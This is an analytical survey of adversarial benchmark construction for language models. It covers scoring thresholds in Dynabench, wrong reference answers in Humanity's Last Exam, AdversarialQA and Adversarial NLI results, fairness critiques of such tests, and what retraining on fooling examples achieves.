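### When shared words decide the score

In extractive question answering, a program makes the first decision about whether the writer has fooled the model. Dynabench compares the two answers using the score

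F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the model's answer + words in the writer's answer)

and counts the model as correct if the score is above 40 percent. This sensibly treats "New York" and "New York City" as the same answer, but it can also hide errors.

In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe writing 100 questions for the contest that the longhorns entered. One question asked what Eric Fellner was working on. The correct answer was "A sequel to Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", but the model answered "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", the name of the first film. The two answers share four words, which gives a score of 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 7), or 73 percent, so the platform counted the model as correct.

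Another question was about when a walkway was open to pedestrians only. The right answer was 5:00 am to 6:00 pm, or to 9:00 pm during daylight saving time. The model answered "5:00 am to 3:30 pm". That answer still scored 53 percent, because "am", "to" and "pm" count as much as the closing time.

If the model copies n words from a correct answer of L words and adds nothing, its score is 2n ÷ (n + L). This is above 40 percent when n is more than a quarter of L, so a model can leave out almost three-quarters of an answer and still be marked correct.

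The same rule can also reject a correct answer. Suppose the writer marks "Elway" and the model copies "Elway, who led the Broncos to victory at age 38". The score is 2 × 1 ÷ (10 + 1), or 18 percent, and the platform would count the model as fooled. Two descriptions of the same person may share no words. A validator who looks only at the writer's question and answer won't notice either problem, so someone also has to compare the model's answer with the writer's.

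Romero Diaz and colleagues judged that 55 of their questions fooled the model, while the platform counted 47. The platform missed 10 of the 55, mainly because of the threshold, and included 2 others that they considered false successes, caused by their own mistakes in marking the answer. Nobody else had yet validated the questions, and the writers had an interest in counting doubtful cases as successes.

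They also noticed that the model tended to give short answers, so they started asking for complete ones. For a question about the "full location" of a television plot, their answer was "A mysterious island somewhere in the South Pacific Ocean" and the model's was "South Pacific Ocean". This scores 50 percent by the formula, which isn't low enough to count as a success. The threshold gives writers a reason to write questions with even longer answers, whether or not anyone would naturally ask them.

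### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Romero Diaz and colleagues suggested using a language model to help compare answers. Phan and colleagues did this for Humanity's Last Exam, using OpenAI's o3-mini to judge whether a model's answer was equivalent to the reference answer. This deals with differences in wording but doesn't help if the reference answer is wrong.

The exam's selection process made wrong reference answers more common. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and about 13,000 of the questions stumped the models and went to expert review. If 3 percent of the attempts had a wrong reference answer and all of those went to review, they would make up about 2,100 of the 13,000, or 16 percent. The reviewers would then have had to find these errors among questions chosen for difficulty. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam"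 chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy in full.

The Decoder was reporting on an audit by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit covered 321 chemistry and biology questions without images. FutureHouse used one of its search tools together with independent experts, and found that published research directly contradicted about 30 percent of the answers and supported about 50 percent. The remaining 20 percent depended on interpretation. Published papers can also be wrong, so the 30 percent is not a count of proven errors.

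The exam's makers responded by revising their paper and adding their own check. They found that experts disagreed with about 18 percent of the answers in a subset focused on biology, chemistry and health. The figure rose to 25 percent if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Much of the gap between their estimate and FutureHouse's may therefore come from the rule for combining experts' opinions.

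In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions, accepting 668 unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. The revised and uncertain questions make up almost three-quarters of the exam, but they weren't necessarily all wrong. Some revisions corrected only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, and the reviewers left many questions as uncertain because they lacked the expertise or evidence to decide.

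The wrong answer in one computer science question shows how an expert can make such a mistake. The question was about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The acceptance probability is

min(1, P_target ÷ P_draft)

where the two probabilities are those that each model gives to the proposed word. If the same model does both jobs, the ratio is 1 and it accepts every word. The reference answer said the rate would be below 1, because graphics processors can produce slightly different numbers in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1. The original contributor had a point about real hardware, but the question was about the method itself.

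After the corrections, GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions without images rose from 33.4 to 43.3 percent. On the ones whose question or answer the reviewers had changed, it rose from 14.4 to 52.5 percent. If the entire gain came from these changed questions, they made up about 26 percent of the test (the overall gain of 9.95 points divided by their gain of 38.04). The same calculation for the other six models in the table gives between 24 and 29 percent.

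These figures also imply that GPT-5.2 scored about 40 percent on the remaining questions, so the corrected ones were easier than the rest, as we would expect if some of them had passed the difficulty test only because the reference answer was wrong. However, the reviewers looked at models' answers when deciding what to correct, which may have moved some reference answers towards the answers models tend to give. Several of the researchers also work for Alibaba's Qwen team, whose models were among those tested. The true effect of the errors could therefore be smaller.

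### Easy for people as well as hard for models

A question can have a correct answer and still be a poor adversarial example because people can't answer it either. As a warning, Romero Diaz and colleagues give one of their own questions, which begins "Despite knowledge of which fact does Buffy still allow herself to pass" and continues through two more clauses. Kiela and colleagues note that human performance fell in an earlier question-answering project, *Beat the AI*, as the researchers used stronger target models. Writers facing a strong model may make their questions harder for people too.

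The simplest way to check is to subtract the model's accuracy from people's accuracy on the same questions. In Wallace and colleagues' live trivia trial, experienced players beat a neural model by 57 points on the adversarial questions and by 30 on ordinary ones. Most of the increase came from the model doing worse, so the writers had made the questions harder for the model but not for people.

Researchers should set a minimum for human accuracy as well as for the gap between human and model accuracy. A question that 95 percent of people and 45 percent of models answer correctly has the same 50-point gap as one that half of people and no models answer correctly.

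Human accuracy also depends on who takes the test. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with this by estimating people's ability and the questions' difficulty together. In a common version, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a(t − b)))

where t is the ability of the person or model, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong answerers from weak ones. If a is 1 and t is two units above b, the chance is 88 percent. A negative a means that stronger answerers do worse, which is often a sign of a wrong reference answer. AdvScore, a measure designed for adversarial datasets, also compares people with models while allowing for differences in ability and for badly written questions.

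The human score should come from people other than the validators who decided which examples to keep. In Adversarial NLI, validators agreed with the writer's label 84 to 86 percent of the time on the development and test sets. But the researchers had already removed the examples where most validators disagreed with the label, so new people would probably score lower.

### A checking procedure

Researchers who want a test set of verified fooling examples could check them as follows:

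1. Tell writers and validators whether outside facts count, and ask writers to record the source of any fact they use and the date of writing.
2. Give each apparent success to two validators who can't see the writer's answer or the model's, and let them mark it as ambiguous or unanswerable.
3. If they disagree, add three more and require four of the five to support the writer's answer.
4. Once the validators have answered, have someone compare the model's answer with the confirmed one, without relying on shared words.
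5. For specialist questions, have a second expert work out the answer before seeing the reference.
6. Mix in fair and faulty examples whose status is known, along with some that the model answered correctly.
7. Test the final set on people who took no part in writing or checking it.

Validators who accept many of the known faulty examples are missing mistakes, and those who reject many of the fair ones are probably removing difficult questions along with bad ones. A falling share of confirmed errors is harder to interpret, because a better model can also cause it, but it is a reason to look at a sample of the rejected examples. Researchers should also recheck any question on which several strong models give the same "wrong" answer, since the reference may be mistaken. If new people do badly on the final set, the examples are too hard or too ambiguous, even if they all passed validation.

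## Judging what a successful tactic shows about the model

A verified fooling example shows that one model got one question wrong. Researchers usually want to draw a broader conclusion, such as that language models are bad at arithmetic or lose track of who "their" refers to. To support it, they also need to know which of the writers' attempts failed to fool the model, and most datasets leave those out.

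### Successes without the attempts

Suppose writers make 800 attempts with distractors, of which 10 percent fool the model, and 50 attempts with temporal questions, of which 60 percent do. If the dataset keeps only the successful attempts, it will contain 80 distractor examples and 30 temporal ones. Someone who reads only the dataset could conclude that distractors are the model's main weakness, although a temporal question was six times as likely to fool it.

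In general, if writers make n_k attempts with tactic k and a fraction r_k of them succeed, the tactic's share of the fooling examples is

n_k × r_k ÷ Σ_j (n_j × r_j)

where the sum covers all tactics. The share can't be split into its two parts afterwards. A common tactic may be one that works well, or one that comes easily to writers and suits many passages. The longhorns met a real version of the invented case, since their temporal questions were very successful but suited few passages, while distractors could go almost anywhere.

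Writers also use a tactic less when it works less well, so the number of successful examples exaggerates changes between models. Suppose a tactic succeeds 40 percent of the time against an old model and 20 percent against a new one, and writers respond by using it half as often. Successes fall to a quarter of their previous number, although the error rate on such questions has only halved.

Adversarial NLI keeps its failed attempts in the training set, but without validated labels or tags. Someone could estimate r_k by having validators check a random sample of these attempts and having an expert tag the sample with Williams and colleagues' scheme. *Models in the Loop* and the Dynabench part of DynaSent also include questions or sentences that the model got right. Kiela and colleagues note that validators also check unsuccessful examples for some Dynabench tasks. This would make the comparison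 easier.

### The same kind of passage, three target models

AdversarialQA, a question-answering dataset, contains only questions that fooled the model, so it has no such record of failures. It is still the best source on how writers respond to a stronger model, because Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) changed the target model and kept almost everything else the same. In *Beat the AI*, they had workers write questions about Wikipedia passages against BiDAF, a recurrent network that predates transformers, and the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. All three models had trained on SQuAD, and their overlap scores on its ordinary questions were 77.5, 90.3 and 93.6 percent, respectively.

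A task paid two dollars and asked workers for up to five questions that the model would answer incorrectly. Workers kept rewriting a question until the model failed. The researchers collected 12,000 successful questions for each target model, at a total cost of about $27,000, including training the workers and validating the questions.

| Target model | Attempts that fooled it | Of these, judged answerable | Mean seconds per task | Human overlap score |
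|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 59.4% | 88.0% | 552 | 78.5 |
| BERT | 47.1% | 85.4% | 722 | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa | 44.0% | 82.6% | 686 | 73.7 |

Multiplying the first two columns gives verified error rates of about 52, 40 and 36 percent. These are far higher than the rates in Adversarial NLI, but the check was lenient, since a question passed if just one of three validators gave the writer's answer. If each validator has a 20 percent chance of agreeing with a wrong answer, about half of the questions with wrong answers pass, compared with 10 percent under Adversarial NLI's rule. Bartolo and colleagues ran this check only on the development and test questions.

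The times are for whole tasks of five questions. If workers completed all five, each success took about 110 seconds against BiDAF, 144 against BERT and 137 against RoBERTa. Dividing by the average number of attempts per success gives 60 to 68 seconds per attempt for all three models. So writers apparently needed more attempts against a stronger model but didn't spend longer on each one. Kiela and colleagues summarise the study as showing that the time per valid example rose with stronger models. It did rise from BiDAF to BERT, but between BERT and RoBERTa it fell slightly, from about 169 seconds to 166, even after allowing for the questions that validators couldn't answer.

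People also found the later questions harder. The human score, which is the overlap between the writer's answer and that of one randomly chosen validator, is almost five points lower on the RoBERTa questions than on the BiDAF ones. The real drop is probably larger, because the researchers had already discarded questions that no validator answered as the writer did, and they discarded more from the RoBERTa set. Some of the questions that beat RoBERTa may therefore exploit a weakness of the model, while others are difficult or badly worded.

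### How the questions changed

Bartolo and colleagues read 100 questions from each set and gave each question up to three labels for what a reader has to do to answer it. The passage stated the answer in nearly the same words as the question for 57 percent of the SQuAD questions, but for only 8 percent of the questions that beat BiDAF. Writers trying to beat a model paraphrased more and asked more questions that require outside knowledge or several steps. Those last two kinds of question became more common as the target model got stronger. The writers also asked for fewer dates, names and numbers, presumably because the models were good at picking out an answer of the right type.

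The writers had some help in finding these tactics. Instructions on their screen advised them not to use words from the passage in their questions. The longest run of words that a question shares with its passage averages 3.0 in SQuAD and 2.2 in the set written against BiDAF, and that advice could account for much of the difference. If all the writers saw the advice, it is less likely to explain the further fall to 2.0 in the set written against RoBERTa. All the writers had also practised on BiDAF before qualifying, whichever model they later faced.

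Comparison questions, such as which of two things is larger, made up 11 percent of the questions that beat BiDAF, 1 percent of those that beat BERT and 3 percent of those that beat RoBERTa. With 100 questions in each sample, the difference between 11 and 1 is unlikely to be chance, though the difference between 1 and 3 easily could be. Bartolo and colleagues conclude that BiDAF is probably worse than the others at comparisons. They also cite results on part of DROP, where 60 percent of the questions they sampled were comparisons. BiDAF scored 8.6, BERT 28.9 and RoBERTa 39.4.

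That evidence is weaker than it looks, because DROP also used BiDAF as its target model, so BiDAF's score on it would be low whatever the questions were about. BiDAF also scored only 13 to 16 on the three adversarial sets after the same training, so it was doing badly at nearly everything. A fairer test would use comparison questions that weren't selected for BiDAF's failures, and check whether BiDAF lags further behind on them than on other questions.

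### Whether the weakness belongs to one model

A writer who fools a model may have found a quirk of that particular trained copy. Bartolo and colleagues tested this by retraining each target model ten times on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. The original copies answered none of the test questions exactly right, because the researchers had kept only questions they failed. The new copies got 11.6 percent right for BiDAF, 18.9 percent for BERT and 16.1 percent for RoBERTa. Retraining the same model therefore removes between a ninth and a fifth of the successes, while the rest reflect something the copies have in common.

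The next table compares different models, again using fresh copies trained only on SQuAD. The scores measure word overlap. Scores on ordinary questions are lower than those given earlier because this test accepts only one answer per question.

| Model tested | Ordinary questions | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 70.1 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 16.8 |
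| BERT | 86.9 | 60.5 | 35.9 | 28.9 |
| RoBERTa | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| People | – | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

The questions written against BiDAF targeted neither BERT nor RoBERTa, so they can serve as a neutral comparison for those two. RoBERTa leads by 3.8 points on them. It leads by 7.6 points on the questions written against BERT and trails by 2.2 on the questions written against RoBERTa. Being the target therefore lowered BERT's relative score by about 4 points and RoBERTa's by about 6. In the separate retraining experiment, BERT averaged 29.4 instead of 35.9 on the questions written against it, which would raise its drop to about 10 points.

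Even 10 points is small compared with the total drop. BERT and RoBERTa both score in the eighties on ordinary questions and lose more than 40 points on questions written against either of them, so most of what writers found was difficult for both. However, RoBERTa is essentially BERT with better training, and two models this similar can share a weakness that a different design would not have. BiDAF has a different design, but its low scores everywhere make it a poor test of whether other designs share the weakness.

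Adversarial NLI shows a similar pattern. The sign of unfairness is clearer there, since the target models in its second and third rounds did worse than guessing on their own round's examples. Nie and colleagues also tested a RoBERTa model trained only on the ordinary collections SNLI and MultiNLI. It scored 25.4 and 22.1 percent on those two rounds, although it was not a target and was trained differently from the targets. BERT trained on the same two collections scored 28.9 and 28.8 percent, even though RoBERTa was about four points better on MultiNLI itself.

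The advantage was reversed in the first round, where BERT was the target. It scored zero because the researchers had selected test examples that the same copy of BERT had gotten wrong. RoBERTa with the same training scored 47.6 percent.

Nie and colleagues also tested XLNet, a model with a different design that they never used as a target. After both models were trained on the same data, including all three adversarial rounds, RoBERTa scored higher on SNLI, MultiNLI and the first round, but XLNet scored higher on the last two rounds, with 50.7 and 48.3 percent against RoBERTa's 48.9 and 44.4. With 1,000 to 1,200 examples per test, chance is an unlikely explanation only for gaps of roughly four points or more, so the reversal is suggestive at best.

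A score below chance mostly shows that related models tend to choose the same wrong label, not that the model has learned less than one that guesses at random. Random guesses would not consistently match the errors for which the researchers selected the examples.

### The objection that such tests are unfair

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this problem on a larger scale in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. Most of their experiments use a program, AFLite, instead of human writers. AFLite uses a target model to turn each example in an existing dataset into a list of numbers. It then fits many weak classifiers to random parts of the data, removes the examples that most of them get right, and repeats the process on what is left.

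They filtered a test with each of 18 language models in turn and looked at how all the others did. Filtering with a stronger model left a harder test. When they filtered MultiNLI with the strongest model, no model scored above 45 percent, although most had scored between 80 and 90 before. A model's rank almost always fell when the filter used the same pretrained model, and it never rose. The order of the other models also changed from one filter to the next. Some of that instability is expected, because a few examples can reorder the models when they all score between 35 and 45 percent.

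The evidence on human-written examples is much more limited, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge. They tested their models on Adversarial NLI and AdversarialQA after ordinary training. In the last two rounds of Adversarial NLI, most models scored at chance and only the largest DeBERTa models did clearly better, while RoBERTa, the target, scored well below chance. But their models included only two of the targets used to build these datasets. Stronger models still tended to do better than weaker ones, so the human-written tests disrupted the ranking less than the filter did.

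Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the target's own score to measure how hard a dataset is. The second recommendation seems right even if the dataset is only slightly unfair to the target, because the target's score depends on how the researchers chose the examples. If they keep only the examples it gets wrong, it scores zero however good it is.

They also found that AFLite tends to keep examples on which human annotators disagree. A filter cannot distinguish hard examples from mislabelled ones, whereas human-written datasets at least have validators to check the labels.

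### Bowman's warning

Samuel Bowman, who led the work on SNLI and is one of Phang's co-authors, takes the argument further in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021). He points out that if a model makes any mistakes, researchers can build a test on which it scores zero. Similar models will also do badly on that test, whatever their ability. Even a careful annotator sometimes disagrees with the majority, he adds, so a test made only of those cases would give that annotator a score of zero too. He concludes that absolute scores on such tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities".

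Comparing a model with people on questions chosen to fool the model can make it look worse than they are, even when both are equally accurate. Suppose a person and a model each answer 90 percent of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. The model is wrong and the person right on 0.10 × 0.90, or 9 percent, of the questions. On a test made up of only those questions, the person would score 100 percent and the model zero. The model is right and the person wrong on another 9 percent, but writers aren't paid to find those questions.

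Bowman mainly objects to how people cite these results. He found papers that used Adversarial NLI as evidence that language models ignore negation or struggle with numerical reasoning, without mentioning that the dataset's writers had been trying to make the models fail. Old results cause a related problem. The sentences that Jia and Liang added to passages in 2017 were much less effective by 2019, as a table of overlap scores in Bowman's paper shows, yet researchers were still citing the original failures as a fact about current systems.

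| Model | Year | Ordinary questions | Most damaging added sentence | One added sentence, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

He thinks such claims do harm. People who run a useful system will stop listening to researchers who insist it doesn't work, even when those researchers warn them about real problems such as bias. Understating what models can do also leaves everyone less prepared for more capable ones. He proposes that anyone who reports a failure say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or a similar one.

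The rule is easy to follow and would have prevented most of the misreadings Bowman lists. But "meaningless" is too strong a word for the scores of models other than the target and its close relatives. RoBERTa's score of 64.3 on questions written against BiDAF is informative about RoBERTa, because nobody chose those questions based on RoBERTa's mistakes. Bowman leaves open whether these tests are good for comparing models. His argument is also weaker against a verified error rate, which also counts the attempts that failed to fool the model and so isn't zero or 100 percent by design.

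### Two replies

When Kiela and colleagues introduced Dynabench, they acknowledged that adversarial data may depend too much on the target model, and proposed using several models with different designs and random initializations. They also suggested testing new models on every round of data, perhaps giving recent rounds more weight, and on good ordinary datasets. Otherwise, a new model could fix the latest weakness but bring back an old one.

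Using several target models spreads the disadvantage but doesn't remove it, because a new model from outside the group would still have an advantage over those inside it. Kiela and colleagues concede that they can't account for future models and can only assume that a group of fairly good current ones is a reasonable substitute. They also say that Adversarial NLI doesn't show dramatically different results across models. That is fair as a description of how far the models are from a good score, since BERT and RoBERTa were both at or below chance on the later rounds, but less fair when ranking the two, because their order is the reverse of their order on MultiNLI.

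Their more basic defence is that the average case isn't what matters most. They argue that the designers of a critical system that includes a model need to know how the model behaves when someone finds its worst weaknesses. This is a good reason to collect adversarial examples, and Bowman would probably not dispute it. But a worst case shows only that a failure is possible, and the designers would still need other data to learn how often it will happen.

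Kovatchev and colleagues, the longhorns team, reply to both papers by name. They grant that their successful questions are unlike ordinary conversation, in which people avoid awkward grammar and ask about whatever is most relevant. But they argue that people can also say and understand surprising things, and that a good model should be able to handle them. They add that some of these questions are more natural than they seem. For example, someone talking to an automated assistant might well ask where somebody was at a certain time, even though a person who can see the passage has little reason to ask.

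One of the team's own questions suggests a limit to this defence of adversarial questions. The defence mentions asking for the difference between a Boeing 737-200 and a 737-200C, which is an ordinary thing to want to know, but the question that fooled the model is much stranger. It is based on a passage that describes the 737-200C as a cargo version that can switch between carrying passengers and freight. The team asked what feature, besides an extended fuselage, one would expect of a hypothetical 737-300C if Boeing kept to the same naming convention. The model answered "automatic wheel", part of a phrase about brakes.

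The reply also answers an objection that isn't the main one in either paper. Phang and colleagues worry that the target model is at a disadvantage, and Bowman worries that its score reveals little about its ability. Both worries would remain even if every question were completely natural. The longhorns' pilots answer these worries better than their argument does, because the team measured both missing parts of the formula. Publishing those figures would have shown which capacities the model lacked. A collection of successful attacks would hide even the general finding that the model handled most tactics well.

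### Scores by type of reasoning

Breaking the target model's score down by type of reasoning doesn't make up for the missing attempts, because the researchers selected only examples that it got wrong. A lower score on numerical examples than on others therefore wouldn't show that numbers are its weakness. The table uses figures from the 2020 version of Williams and colleagues' study and covers the third round of Adversarial NLI, for which the target was RoBERTa-Large.

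| Model | Numerical | Basic | Reference | Tricky | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large, a target in this round | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| BERT-Large, the round 1 target | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| BERT-Base | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The numbers are the average probability the model gave to the correct label, not its accuracy. With three labels, a model that gives the correct one 0.4 is right if the other two get 0.3 each, but wrong if one of them gets 0.6. Guessing would give an average of 0.33.

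The target model's scores are low and nearly the same across types, as expected given how the examples were selected. The scores of the two smaller models at the bottom of the table are more informative, since both had trained on all three rounds and neither was a target. RoBERTa-Base did much better than BERT-Base on numerical examples, while BERT-Base did better on basic ones. RoBERTa-Base's lead is the more convincing because the writers in this round were trying to fool a larger RoBERTa model, which should have put RoBERTa-Base at a disadvantage. Numbers therefore seem to be a particular weakness of BERT-Base, and one that a model of similar size can largely avoid. But even the best scores in the table are not far above chance, so none of these models had mastered any of the types.

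Selection can also make one kind of text look easier than another. Williams and colleagues report that the third round's target model gave the correct label an average probability of 0.55 on examples about Wikipedia passages, and between 0.22 and 0.26 on those about news, fiction and the other sources. They call Wikipedia the least difficult kind of text. But most of the Wikipedia examples come from the first two rounds, when this model was not the target, and it had trained on those rounds' training data. All the news and fiction examples come from the third round, when it was the target. The model averaged roughly 0.7 on the first round and 0.45 on the second, which is enough to produce the higher Wikipedia figure even if Wikipedia text is no easier than any other.

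Williams and colleagues also correlated different models' predictions to see whether the models make the same mistakes. The two target models from the second and third rounds had a correlation of 0.70, and so did BERT-Base and ALBERT. A group that included XLNet, BART and a small version of BERT also agreed closely with each other, but their predictions had a negative correlation with the correct labels. These models may share a weakness, or there may have been a fault in how the researchers trained or scored them. By comparison, Nie and colleagues' XLNet, trained on the same collections, labelled 55 percent of the Adversarial NLI test set correctly. If the cause was a technical fault, the models' agreement wouldn't show that writers had found a general weakness.

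### Reading a current model's score

A model of 2025 or 2026 is not a close copy of BERT or RoBERTa, so its score on Adversarial NLI should suffer less from the unfairness that Phang and colleagues describe. But the examples have been public since 2019, and a large model may have trained on them. If it remembers the labels of a share c of the test and would get a fraction a of the rest right, its score is

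S = c + (1 − c) × a, which gives a = (S − c) ÷ (1 − c)

A score of 80 percent would mean a true accuracy of 80 percent if the model remembered none of the labels, and 67 percent if it remembered 40 percent of them. People outside the company that trained the model rarely know what share it remembered. Nie and colleagues reserved some writers for the test set, but those writers' examples don't help, because they are public too.

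Editing the examples is a more promising check. In the example about the cricketer John Barnard, the context gives the years 1794 and 1878, and the hypothesis that he died before his fifth birthday is false. Changing 1878 to 1797 makes it true. A model that subtracts the years will change its answer, while one that has memorized the example may not. Accuracy on a few hundred edited examples, checked by validators, would be a better guide to the model's abilities than its score on the originals.

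A high score that survives this check shows that the model can handle what fooled earlier models in 2019. Writers working against it today might still find new ways to fool it, and only a new round would show how often. A perfect score on the original examples would be suspicious, because Williams and colleagues' expert disagreed with some of the labels and others have gone out of date. If a model is told it is 2026 and still labels "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old" as true, the answer was probably in its training data.

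## Training on the examples and seeing whether the tactics stop working

If a model fails on numerical examples because it has seen too few of them, training on more should make numerical tactics less effective. Researchers can test this explanation by adding the fooling examples to the training data and checking whether the retrained model still makes the same kind of error, both on similar examples they held back and on new ones that people write to fool it.

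To show that the tactics have stopped working, a retrained model has to do better on the original examples than a fresh copy of the target model trained on the same ordinary data. Bartolo and colleagues found in *Beat the AI* that even such a copy gets some of them right. The retrained model should also beat a model given the same number of extra ordinary examples, since more data of any kind may help.

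### What each round of Adversarial NLI taught the models

RoBERTa trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI labelled 47.6 percent of the round 1 test correctly. When Nie and colleagues added all three adversarial rounds and FEVER, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia, to the training data, it reached 73.8 percent. Its scores on the later rounds roughly doubled, but only to 48.9 percent in round 2 and 44.4 percent in round 3. Guessing would give 33 percent.

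RoBERTa was the target in those two rounds, which lowers its starting scores. BERT's results show more clearly what each round's training examples added.

| BERT's training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| Same, plus round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| Same, plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| Same, plus all three rounds | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% |

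Training on round 2 raised BERT's score on the round 2 test by 12.6 points, but its score on the round 3 test by only 4.1. Training on round 1 added only 3.7 points on round 2. The models mostly learned to handle what writers had already found. The small gains on later rounds are partly by design, because writers in each new round looked for what a retrained model still got wrong.

New writers fooled the retrained models only slightly less often. The verified error rate fell from 8.1 percent in round 2 to 6.9 percent in the Wikipedia part of round 3, which used the same kind of model and text, although the researchers had added about 45,000 training examples.

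More data alone does not explain the gains on the test sets. In one comparison, Nie and colleagues replaced about 163,000 of the 943,000 SNLI and MultiNLI examples with adversarial ones, keeping the total the same. RoBERTa's accuracy on the development sets rose from 48.0 to 73.3 percent in round 1, from 24.8 to 42.4 percent in round 2 and from 31.1 to 40.5 percent in round 3. They say the adversarial data also improved performance on SNLI and MultiNLI. Those scores changed by 0.1 points at most, but the model did no worse on them despite training on about 163,000 fewer ordinary examples.

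It is less clear whether the model learned to reason about the later rounds' examples. Before training on the adversarial examples, a version of RoBERTa that never saw the contexts scored 29.4 percent on round 2 and 32.2 percent on round 3. After training on all the data, it scored 46.3 and 42.8 percent, only 2.6 and 1.6 points below the full model. It must have learned something from the way writers phrase their hypotheses, and the full model may also have improved by picking up a new shortcut.

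Nie and colleagues conclude that these tests are very difficult. They rule out poor training data as the explanation because RoBERTa trained on Adversarial NLI alone scored about 86 percent on MultiNLI, the same as BERT trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. This result shows that the examples can teach a model to use the context, but not that the model did so on rounds 2 and 3.

Tests of single skills show better which gaps the examples filled. Nie and colleagues used a set of "stress tests" published in 2018, before RoBERTa existed. Adding the adversarial data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1 to 80.6 percent, and on antonyms from 81.6 to 85.9 percent. Accuracy on negation rose only from 61.9 to 62.2 percent, and accuracy on examples with many shared words fell slightly. Nie and colleagues say the data was particularly useful for all four, but the figures support this only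 for numbers and antonyms. Writers' numerical tactics seem to have exposed a gap that examples could fill. Negation was also common in the fooling examples, so either the model learned little about negation from them or the stress test uses negation differently.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Three rounds may be too few to show where repeated retraining leads. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran twenty rounds by limiting the task to ten paragraphs from Project Gutenberg. (Wallace also led the earlier trivia study, a separate project.) Workers wrote hypotheses that the passage either showed to be true or did not, so "false" and "undetermined" counted as one label.

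One group of workers had no model to fool. Another wrote against a fixed RoBERTa model. The third also wrote against RoBERTa, but the researchers retrained it after every round on everything the group had written so far. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses, of which about 7,000 passed a strict check by at least three validators. To compare the three collections, eight researchers, with no model to fool, wrote 1,000 test examples about the same passages.

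The model trained on ordinary examples was the most accurate for the first four rounds, but its accuracy then levelled off. After twenty rounds, the model trained on examples written against the changing target reached 84.4 percent. It made 26 percent fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary examples, which implies that the latter scored about 79 percent. The model trained on examples written against the unchanging target scored between the two. People scored 93.2 percent, well above the best model, even though that model had about 700 training examples per passage.

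Writers whose target model never changed fooled it about as often at the end as at the start, while writers facing the retrained model succeeded less and less. Both groups had the same passages and rules, so the decline probably came from retraining and not from writers losing interest. Adversarial NLI had no comparison group working against an unchanging model.

Wallace and colleagues report that the examples written against the changing target were the most varied. In samples of equal size, they contained 25,600 different word pairs, compared with 23,300 in the examples written with no model. But they were about 20 percent longer, which could explain the difference. A better measure is how similar each example is to its closest match, with lower scores meaning less repetition. The average was 39.5 for the changing target, 41.2 with no model and 41.9 for the unchanging target. Writers facing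 a model that never changes can keep using a trick that works, as some did in the DynaSent pilots.

The adversarial examples also appeared to contain fewer shortcuts. A classifier that couldn't see the context scored 69.7 percent on the examples written against the changing target and 75.4 percent on the ordinary ones. However, the ordinary examples also had less balanced labels. Always choosing the more common label would have scored about 55 percent on the adversarial examples and 59 percent on the ordinary ones, so the classifier beat this baseline by 15 and 17 points respectively.

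The benefit carried over to another model, ALBERT, but was smaller. It scored 85.8 percent after training on the examples for the changing target, 2.7 points more than after training on ordinary examples. The extra examples taught the models more about these ten passages but did not measurably improve their performance on other texts. On MultiNLI and on HANS, a test for shortcuts based on shared words, all three RoBERTa models scored about the same as the model Wallace and colleagues had started with.

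### A randomized comparison with ordinary questions

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran a single round on thousands of passages. They randomly assigned 741 workers to write questions meant to fool BERT, questions meant to fool ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model involved. All saw passages from the same pool and earned the same base pay, and those trying to fool a model earned another 15 cents for each question it got wrong.

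For each passage, the researchers counted the questions that had fooled BERT. They then built three training sets with that many questions per passage: the fooling questions themselves, a random sample of all the questions the adversarial writers had produced, and a random sample of ordinary questions. Each set had about 11,300 questions. They also tried adding each set to 23,100 existing questions.

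The next table gives the average share of questions that BERT and RoBERTa answered exactly right on twelve outside datasets, calculated from the published scores.

| Training data | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Existing questions only | 20% | 47% |
| Fooling questions only | 23% | 38% |
| Random adversarial questions only | 30% | 43% |
| Ordinary questions only | 33% | 44% |
| Existing plus fooling | 29% | 42% |
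| Existing plus random adversarial | 34% | 47% |
| Existing plus ordinary | 35% | 48% |

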